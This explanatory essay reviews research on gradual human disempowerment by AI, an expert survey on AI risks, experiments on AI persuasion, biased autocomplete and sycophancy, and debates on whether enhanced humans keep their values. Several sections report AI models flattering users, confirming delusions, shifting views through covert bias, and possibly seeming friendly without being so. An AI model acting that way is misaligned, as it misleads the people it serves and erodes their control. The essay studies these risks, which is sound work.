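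Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which farmers, drivers and baristas supply because customers can pay for it. Most customers can pay because other people want their work. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. If AI does most of the work, workers will by default stop receiving that income, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. Firms and students who expect this may stop investing in human skills early, which would make AI replace workers sooner.

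In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. So even if AI assistants made people more productive and better paid for a decade, that would not show that the arrangement was stable. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, the milder one, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

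Culture depends on people too. A set of beliefs that destroyed the communities holding it would usually disappear with them, which has limited how harmful an ideology could become. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered later models' training data, and unrelated models now easily adopt the character. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, though people who found Sydney fascinating did a lot to help it spread.

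States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil, which has less need to care what its citizens think. The researchers expect elections to continue. Politicians would still vote on laws, but might ask AI systems what to propose, how to word it and what the existing law means. Each politician would be augmented and formally in charge, like the bank manager with 14 seconds for each loan.

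The economy, culture and the state may not keep one another in check. The state can regulate the market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way, as when tobacco companies used their money to sway both governments and public attitudes. A remedy in one place can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the state also polices AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what citizens read. Giving citizens more power over the state would increase the effect on the state of any influence AI has had on their opinions.

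### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in 2025 that people were never really in control. He pointed out that one person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to rob an individual. He expected many competing AI systems with human owners and saw no reason why systems in China and America would conspire against people.

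This is a good argument against a conspiracy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the damage to come from competition, in which companies and states that keep people involved lose to those that don't. Cowen's individual is also safer than he looks partly because other people benefit from what he produces and buys, and that is the protection people could lose.

Ownership is a more serious objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people could lose control. Shareholders already profit from companies they don't work for, and could continue to if AI ran everything. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich this way, but they expect decisions to become too fast and complicated for owners to follow, and think some AI systems might in effect own themselves. The law could forbid such self-ownership. But most people own very little, so ownership is a better reason to think that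 some humans would keep control than that most would.

The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, and pensioners in many countries who no longer work still have a lot of political influence, so rights can outlast the economic need for the people who hold them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that countries should settle who controls AI revenue before that revenue arrives. Norway's police and officials are also still human, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can run without its citizens.

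People might also notice the danger in time, especially if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with its user isn't enough. An honest adviser might tell a factory owner that replacing her staff would add slightly to a problem for humanity, and that keeping them would bankrupt her. She would need an agreement with her competitors. AI could help negotiate it, but each of them would still be tempted to break it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

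The argument is also hard to test, because its early stages would look like prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. None of these indicators directly measures control, since a company might let AI make most of its decisions and still have directors who could reverse them.

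### What 272 experts expected

Direct evidence is scarce, but surveys give some idea of how seriously experts take these risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and revise their answers. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 people completed.

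For each of 24 risks that they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 3 could mean up to 99 casualties and level 4 up to a million deaths. Level 5 could mean more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming nobody would take new precautions and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

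"Power centralization" had an average severity of 3.47 without new precautions, just below the highest score of 3.49. The experts gave it an 18.0 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12.1 to 24.8, and an 11 per cent chance with pragmatic precautions. According to the research team's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, even a 10 per cent chance over five years would be intolerable under most established risk frameworks. When the experts picked their three greatest worries from the whole list, 23.5 per cent chose this one, and only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often.

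"Loss of human agency" covered both people handing key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. It was not among the five most severe risks, so its average score was at most 3.44. With pragmatic precautions, the experts still gave all 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. Only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and loss of human agency was not one of them, so the experts' estimate for it was between 5 and 10 per cent.

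These figures don't estimate the chance of a dystopia, because they also cover lesser harms. A loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic but wouldn't make anyone permanently powerless, and the definition of power centralization includes an unfair distribution of benefits. The experts were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than others and less accurate than practised forecasters.

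The scale may also have made loss of agency look milder than the experts think it is. It covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, but not harm to human agency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that slow social changes may be harder to place on the scale than attacks. The 2030 cut-off also matters. One expert expected people to neglect this risk for the next five years, even though those might be the only years when they could still avoid the worst outcomes.

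## How AI advice can change what people believe and value

If advice changes what a person wants to refuse, she can lose something while keeping all her skills and the power to refuse. Advice has always changed people, often for the better, but hundreds of millions of people now get it from a few AI models, whose makers can change the advice with an update. A device that altered the brain directly could change people's values without any advice, but ordinary text is enough to change their opinions.

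### Learning and value drift

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether his elderly mother should move into a care home. The assistant might persuade him with facts and arguments for moving her. It might flatter him by saying that whatever he already wanted to do is right. It might narrow his options by listing three good care homes without mentioning that a carer could visit his mother where she lives now. Or he might defer to it, asking what to do and then doing it.

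Any of these could leave him better off. If he learns that his mother is likely to fall and changes his mind about the care home, he knows more but his values are the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines "values" as deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. Values can change for good reasons too, as when a conversation leads someone to care about animals for the first time.

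When AI advice changes what a person believes or values, the change counts as learning if they would still endorse it after finding out how it came about and hearing the best case against it. Otherwise it is error, or value drift if it affects what they care about. Suppose that after weeks of conversation with an AI assistant, a man feels he owes his mother less than he used to think. If he would reject that view on discovering that the assistant's maker earns a commission from care homes, his values have drifted.

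Carter's stricter test requires bypassing a person's faculties. Few conversations would meet it, because the man has to read and understand what the assistant writes. But Carter says only that meeting the test is sufficient for manipulation, so a conversation that doesn't meet it may still be manipulative.

Researchers have mostly measured opinions and intentions, which are easier to observe than values. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of how easily people change their minds than of whether they would endorse those changes.

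### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

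The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
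| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant.

The AI seems to have won simply by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

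Persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also very bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Someone who changes their mind after such a conversation probably can't tell whether they learned a lot or absorbed a lot of errors.

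In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7p. The stakes were tiny, but the result shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they tell a researcher.

Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasive AI to help whoever can afford the best models, although cheap persuasion could also help a small charity against a rich opponent. Equal access wouldn't fully solve the problem, because even if both sides of a referendum campaign use the same model, its maker can still decide which positions it will argue for.

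### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

Autocomplete suggestions are harder to recognise as persuasion than arguments are, because the writer is thinking about her own next sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

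Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on issues including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI writing assistant's position, according to the 2026 abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the change at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and adds that attitudes shifted even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views.

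Warning people that the AI's writing suggestions were biased, either before or after they wrote, made no real difference. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions also moved opinions more than ready-written arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people in effect writing the biased view themselves, which can lead them to believe it.

If that is right, this kind of influence is harder to defend as learning than persuasion by open argument. A writer can look for a reply to an argument, but she has little reason to question a sentence she thinks of as her own. However, the researchers biased these assistants on purpose. A commercial assistant may be less biased, or biased in different directions on different subjects.

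### Advice that tells people they are right

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. For one test, detailed in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

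The preprint also reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Some talked to a version that was about as sycophantic as commercial products, and the others talked to a version that wasn't sycophantic. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In a second experiment, 804 people read an invented dispute and an AI reply to it, and the effects were larger.

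Part of the reason may be that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. The Decoder reports that using a neutral tone instead of a friendly one made no difference, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI.

These experiments compared two AI models, so they can't show how much of the gap came from the flattering model making people more stubborn and how much from the other making them more apologetic. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some people may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured what people intended to do but didn't check whether anyone made up with a friend.

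More worryingly, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. AI companies train their models partly on users' ratings, so they may make the models more flattering without intending to.

### What happens in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, rather than situations designed for an experiment. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude models classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. Few outsiders could get such data, but the company was assessing its own product and using that product to do it. In a check against human ratings, over 95 per cent of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of severity.

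The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone "disempowered", meaning that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. They rated the potential for each harm because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. They then looked for signs that the harm had occurred.

| Risk | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
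|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on the AI to say what is right | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions across much of her life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but 0.076 per cent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000 a day. The rates also vary a lot by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

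The AI agreed with what users already suspected, such as that strangers were following them, more often than it made up facts, which it seldom did. In other conversations, people asked whether their partner was manipulating them, and the AI gave a firm answer after hearing only one side. Some users sent AI-written messages to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

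Most of these users had asked for the verdict or the script. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't harmful in itself, since patients sensibly defer to doctors, but it becomes a problem when it leads people to act against their own values. People may also defer to a chatbot for poor reasons, such as perceiving a mind behind its fluent text. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest calling this perception "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They think it may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer.

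The lack of confirmed cases of distorted values is not very reassuring, because the method could find them only if users recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had drifted would be unlikely to do so. Similarly, most users who had adopted distorted beliefs continued to believe them.

Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, though this may partly reflect a change in who was leaving ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, except where they had later regretted an action or a judgement. That fits what Cheng and colleagues found about flattery. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses in training to imitate human preferences, and found that choosing the answers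 it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were.

### Whether people are becoming more alike

If many people take suggestions from the same few models, they may start to write and think alike, even if nobody is trying to persuade them. The evidence is clearest for style. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites research showing that AI models favour particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes a study in which writing with AI pushed people towards Western norms. Indian authors, for example, described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms.

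AI advice can also make people's ideas more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories written with AI ideas were better on average, but those stories were more like one another. Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the AI, even though it left readers with less variety.

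People who use similar wording can still hold different beliefs, and it does little harm if business letters all sound alike. Having fewer options matters more when people are choosing how to live. If an assistant gives every family the same three answers to the care question, a fourth option that would suit some of them may gradually disappear because nobody asks for it.

### When models learn from people who learned from models

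AI companies train new models on what people write and which answers they prefer, and both may already reflect earlier models. A small model of this loop shows what could happen. Each round, every user moves 10 per cent of the way towards the assistant's view, while the assistant moves 10 per cent of the way towards the users' average. If $u_i$ is the view of user $i$, $\bar{u}$ is the users' average and $a$ is the assistant's view, then:

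$$u_i \rightarrow 0.9\,u_i + 0.1\,a \qquad\qquad a \rightarrow 0.9\,a + 0.1\,\bar{u}$$

Suppose the users' average view is 40 on some scale and the assistant starts at 60. The two move toward each other and settle at the midpoint, 50. The gap between any two users' views shrinks by a tenth each round, so after ten rounds it is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, of its original size. Two people who began at 20 and 60 are then at about 42 and 56.

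If the maker instead keeps the assistant fixed at 60, the users' average reaches 53 after ten rounds and eventually 60. The differences between users shrink exactly as fast as before. An assistant that learns from its users therefore lets them influence where they end up, but it does not preserve their differences.

This model leaves out truth and confidence, which *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) includes. In the paper's model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect evidence and tell an AI what they think. The AI combines their views and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it includes her own earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion twice and becomes more confident. The AI then learns from her increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

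Let $N-1$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI gives to each person's stated view, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value. The group becomes locked in to a false answer if:

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in. Confidence then grows faster than new evidence comes in, and early mistakes become permanent, whereas at lower weights everyone eventually finds the truth. The result implies that a locked-in group is wrong, but the error may be small. Larger groups aren't necessarily more likely to lock in, since people and AI systems may give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions.

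Qiu and colleagues also simulated the feedback loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. One hundred copies played people with opinions on topics such as population decline, and another copy played a trusted authority that secretly drew its views from the group. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the range, whereas simple averaging would have left them in the middle. But every simulated person was the same model, instructed how far to trust the authority, so real people might well behave differently.

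The researchers analysed a year of real ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 users of a public website. They measured how varied the ideas in users' own messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures showed an effect in the same direction, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence. It also concerns what people brought up with a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe.

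There is better evidence that people copy an AI's bias. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed. The task was trivial and people had little reason to insist on their first impression, but even a small influence can add up if a feedback loop repeats it often enough.

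### How long the changes last

Most experiments measure people's views minutes after a conversation, and people may later return to their earlier views. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among those who replied about the policy proposals, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

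This is good evidence against the idea that one conversation permanently changes someone's politics, but weaker evidence about assistants that people use every day. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, add to it or stop working once people have heard the arguments. Participants were also paid, whereas campaigners would have to get voters to spend 14 minutes reading messages from a stranger. An assistant that someone already relies on wouldn't have that difficulty.

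People also get views from their families, colleagues and newspapers. If each user in the small model also moves 10 per cent of the way towards her other sources' view every round, and that view stays at her starting point, the differences between users never fall below half their original size. If the assistant also keeps learning from its users, their average eventually returns to 40. This protection depends on the other sources being independent, so it weakens if her newspaper and colleagues write with the same assistant.

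### Correcting false beliefs

AI advice can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their specific reasons for believing it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This challenges the common assumption that facts rarely persuade conspiracy theorists. The participants became less convinced after hearing evidence against their theory, which looks much more like learning than manipulation.

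AI can also counter prejudice. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women after seeing descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Their choices became more stereotyped when the descriptions reinforced stereotypes, and the bias reversed when the descriptions challenged them.

AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by Costello and colleagues, reports experiments with the opposite result to the 2024 study. Since people are poor at telling an AI's false claims from its true ones, they can't rely on their own judgement to accept only accurate corrections. Whether AI advice makes them better informed therefore depends heavily on how companies train the AI and whether outsiders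 can check.

Outsiders can, in principle, check an assistant's claims about vaccines or election results against the evidence, but there is no comparable evidence about what a man should feel he owes his mother. An assistant could ask what matters to him and set out more than one view before giving its own. That would make it easier for him to reflect on the answer, but he might well give a higher rating to an assistant that just told him he was a good son.

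## Whether an enhanced mind would keep its values

Advice can change someone's values only through what she reads or hears, but enhancement changes the mind she uses to judge that advice. Even so, some of the people most afraid of AI want to make humans more intelligent, because they would rather trust a brilliant person than an equally capable machine. Their plan works only if people still care about roughly the same things after becoming much more intelligent.

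### The claim that humans start out aligned

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans come "pre-aligned". The most intelligent people alive have the same basic social motives as everyone else. They don't expect modestly smarter people to develop alien motives, because such people would have essentially the same kind of brain and the same emotions. An AI system has a very different kind of mind, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it can learn to sound friendly without being friendly.

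Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI development and give enhanced researchers years or decades to solve the alignment problem. These researchers would be one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, which is a large enhancement, though small compared with superintelligence. They might notice when they were fooling themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares say the researchers should be visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution that gives them good incentives, but accept that people could still reasonably fear a power grab.

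These conditions weaken the claim, because nobody would need to select altruistic people if all humans were already aligned. "Pre-aligned" seems to mean only that choosing and supervising decent people is a familiar problem.

*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes much further, claiming that biological superintelligence would avoid the alignment problem entirely. Its examples include engineered brains in larger skulls and computer simulations of brains. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't support this claim, because it relies on enhanced people being very similar to people today.

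### Why Millidge thinks people are harder to align

The AI researcher Beren Millidge takes almost the opposite view. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, Millidge (2025) imagines laboratories that create millions of embryos, then edit and select them for intelligence. At a very rough $100,000 per child, $1 trillion a year would pay for about 10 million children. Society would soon depend on the decisions of these enhanced people. If they cared little about ordinary people, they could push them aside or even wipe them out, much as a misaligned AI could.

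Millidge thinks humans are a bad starting point because they want power, status and pleasure for themselves, some plot and betray, and wealth or power tends to corrupt those who get it. He also thinks developers have far more control over an AI system than anyone has over a growing child. They choose its training data, can read much of its reasoning, and can decode some of its internal states without the system detecting it. If they find a fault, they can restore an earlier version and train it again. Once they have a version they trust, they can copy it exactly.

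Parents can't fully control what a child learns. She finds her own friends and books, and may learn the opposite of what her teachers intend. Brain scans can't reliably reveal whether she is plotting something, and she would know she was being scanned. Enhanced people would also differ from one another, so success with one wouldn't guarantee success with the next.

Genes don't offer much control over values either, because nobody knows in detail how they affect character. To find out whether a particular genome produces a kind adult, researchers would have to create a child with it and wait about 20 years. Millidge asks what society would do if a tenth of a cohort turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Society could kill them, imprison them for life or try to brainwash them, and he thinks such choices would quickly lead to a dystopia.

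He concludes that if people can't align AI systems with all these tools, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. But he compares only the tools available, not how much they have to accomplish. Parents have none of these tools, and most children still grow up unwilling to kill anyone. AI developers may need them just to give a system the values an ordinary child develops without them.

Millidge replies that the morals people most want to pass on are mainly cultural. People learn them largely through language, so a language model can learn them from text, and he thinks current models already understand ordinary morality very well. He may be right, but a con artist also understands his victims' morals, and it is harder to tell whether a model would act on those morals when it could gain by ignoring them. If values are cultural, an enhanced child could also learn them from her family and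 friends, so the argument supports both sides.

### The argument from similarity

The LessWrong author kh replied to Millidge in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. Millidge had conceded only one advantage of human enhancement, that it would arrive decades later and leave more time to prepare. kh lists many others but doesn't weigh them against the advantages of AI.

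The most important argument is from similarity. Suppose a small change to how a mind is built generally makes only a small change to its values. People who grow up in today's societies have pretty good values, so slightly modified people in slightly modified societies should too. kh compares this to archery with a target drawn around arrows that have already landed. An archer who wants to hit the target again should shoot a similar arrow in a similar way.

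People also have long experience of raising children. Voters and politicians have a much better idea of what millions of Einsteins would be like than of what a crowd of AI systems would be like. Biological enhancement would be slow, so researchers and governments could think about each step before taking the next.

Some of kh's reasons would protect ordinary people even if enhanced people cared about them a little less. Both groups would need the same air and food. Enhanced people would be expensive to raise and feed, so employers would probably keep hiring ordinary workers for a long time. Enhanced people would also grow up in many families and countries, with no single owner. A law that stopped them from cheating one another's parents out of a house would also protect the Amish.

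A commenter on kh's post thought that if psychopaths made up 1 per cent of enhanced people, the others could deal with them, but that 10 per cent would be rather high. This is the moral-majority argument again, and it works only if most of the others have kept their values.

### When the added part is an AI system

Much of kh's case applies only to biological enhancement. Someone who links her mind closely to an AI system keeps her own brain, upbringing and emotions, but the AI is the kind of mind that Yudkowsky and Soares distrust. As it improves and does more of the thinking, the partnership becomes less like a human mind, even if her brain doesn't change.

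The argument from slowness also fails, because a company can update an AI system overnight. People can't draw on long experience either, because nobody has yet grown up with a capable AI assistant from infancy. One company might supply the added part of millions of minds. Because AI labour is cheap to copy, the cost of raising enhanced workers no longer offers the protection kh expects. The AI also doesn't share the user's need for air and food.

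The maker can inspect, pause and restore the AI part of an enhanced mind, which removes some of Millidge's objections to enhancing people. However, restoring the software doesn't undo its effects on the user. If an assistant spends six months making someone suspicious of her family, she may stay suspicious for years after the company restores the old version.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about people linked to a digital learning system, is more hopeful. It argues that people have more control over how their own values change than AI companies have over a future AI's values, because people can observe their own minds, and that greater intelligence and better knowledge of the brain would improve this ability. In the proposed design, the digital system would turn its signals back into ordinary brain activity every few layers so that the user could notice what it was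 doing. The post acknowledges that nobody can specify the right algorithm until more is known about how neurons learn. It also recommends choosing people with long records of helping others and interviewing their friends and relatives.

The proposal depends heavily on people noticing changes in themselves. Most people who wrote with the biased writing assistants didn't notice any. More intelligent people might notice more, but the post gives no experimental evidence that they would.

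A commenter on the post would look for people who had kept difficult promises without expecting a reward. General kindness might turn into a wish to create as much happiness as possible, even by replacing existing people with other beings. A promise to help the people who already exist is harder to reinterpret in that way.

### Whether small steps keep the total small

kh's similarity argument is strongest for a single small change. Even there, it could fail, because a physically small change can have a large effect. An injury to a small part of the brain can change someone's character while leaving most of her memory intact, and some patients have had personality changes during brain stimulation.

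But suppose that every step really does change values only slightly. Imagine a scale that measures how far values have moved from where they started, with 1.0 standing for a change that people today would find appalling. No step moves them by more than $\delta = 0.01$. If all $n$ steps push the same way, the total can reach:

$$n\delta = 100 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

If each step is instead equally likely to push values either way, independently of the others, many of the steps cancel out. The typical distance from the start is then:

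$$\sqrt{n}\,\delta = 10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$$

The table also shows what happens if all the changes push the same way but someone removes a tenth of the accumulated change after each step.

| Steps | Same direction | Random and independent | Same direction, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | about 0.03 | about 0.06 |
| 100 | 1.00 | about 0.10 | about 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | about 0.32 | about 0.09 |

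Small changes can therefore add up to a large one. They may well push in the same direction, because the people who choose them often want the same thing each time. Parents might repeatedly choose slightly more competitive children, or a company might keep choosing updates that make users slightly more dependent. The commenter who discussed psychopaths suggested making the errors less alike. They would be happy to hand the future to about ten enhanced clones of themselves, perhaps with different edits in each. Using different edits would help with errors caused by particular edits, but all ten clones would share any faults of the original.

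With correction, the total never exceeds 0.09, however many steps follow. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (Millidge, 2025) makes the general argument about AI systems that improve themselves (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Slight turbulence could make a rocket miss Mars by millions of kilometres if engineers never steered it after launch. Engineers measure the rocket's course and adjust it along the way, so the launch angle doesn't have to be perfect.

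The same method requires a way to measure changes in values, a way to reverse them and a target to steer towards. It also requires a short delay. Millidge warns that a long one can make a controllable system uncontrollable. He points out that people could pause an AI between rounds of improvement to test it.

The important measure is how many changes people make before they see the result of the first. Suppose clinics introduce new genetic edits every five years and need 20 years to see how the first children turn out. By then, they will have introduced four more sets of edits. If a company updates an AI assistant every two months, and changes in its users' values take two years to show, it will have released twelve more updates by then. The company finds the problem ten times sooner, but after three times as many additional changes. It could pause its updates while it waited, but it would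 risk losing customers to a competitor that didn't.

People also have to compare the result with the right starting point. If each generation compares itself only with its parents, it finds a change of 0.01 every time, even after the total has reached 1.0. But people can't treat today's values as the permanent target either. Millidge notes that most past societies would see modern values as a great decline. If slave owners had run a system for correcting values, it would have treated abolition as an error.

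kh thinks careful reflection can distinguish progress from drift, at least roughly. A change isn't right just because it was likely to happen, but it may be right if people reach it by understanding more and becoming better versions of themselves. Millidge had argued that nobody can test whether past changes were progress of this kind, because there is no alternative history to compare them with. He is right that people can't prove it, but they can still check whether a change depended on false beliefs or deception.

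### Why a simulated brain might drift more

Brain emulation means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer, perhaps with improvements. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen expects a much greater risk of value drift from emulation than from the other methods he considers, most of which start with a working human brain and modify it.

His first reason is that the structures beneath the cortex (the brain's outer layer) are especially important for values. They vary more in their physical make-up than the cortex does, so modelling them accurately would take much more work. A simulation might therefore become good at reasoning before it had the right motives.

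His second reason is that the builders would copy what they could and fill the gaps by trial and error. There would be many gaps, since scientists know little about what happens inside a neuron over more than about five seconds. Suppose a simulated mathematician proves theorems as well as the original but no longer cares about her daughter. Her employers would soon notice if her proofs were wrong, but they might never notice that she had stopped caring about her daughter. If they judged each version by its proofs, they could keep making her a better mathematician without correcting this.

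A simulation would at least be easier to correct, because its operators could pause it, copy it and restore an earlier version. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests that a mind improving itself could keep an earlier version to examine the new one and undo bad changes. This could limit later drift, but if the first simulation was already faulty, the earlier version would have the same fault. The operators would also be able to pause, copy and edit a person, which is a reason to worry about who they are.

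### Judging a change from the other side

People with ordinary brains can't save an earlier version of themselves, so once they have changed, they can judge the change only with their changed minds.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied this problem through what she calls transformative experiences, which teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first part with the durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Descriptions can't tell someone who has never tried it how it will taste to her or how she will value it. Paul's main example of a full transformation is having a child, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, because parents often rearrange their goals around the child. She also imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. Friends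 who have done it recommend it, but they now have a vampire's preferences.

Before the change, a person can't tell how good the new life would be for her, and she doesn't know whether to judge it by her present preferences or her future ones. That makes it hard to follow the usual advice to choose whatever will probably turn out best for oneself. *Cognitive enhancement as transformative experience* applies Paul's idea to enhancement through brain stimulation and suggests that it may limit research on enhancement more generally. If people can't imagine being far more intelligent, asking them whether they would like it may not reveal much.

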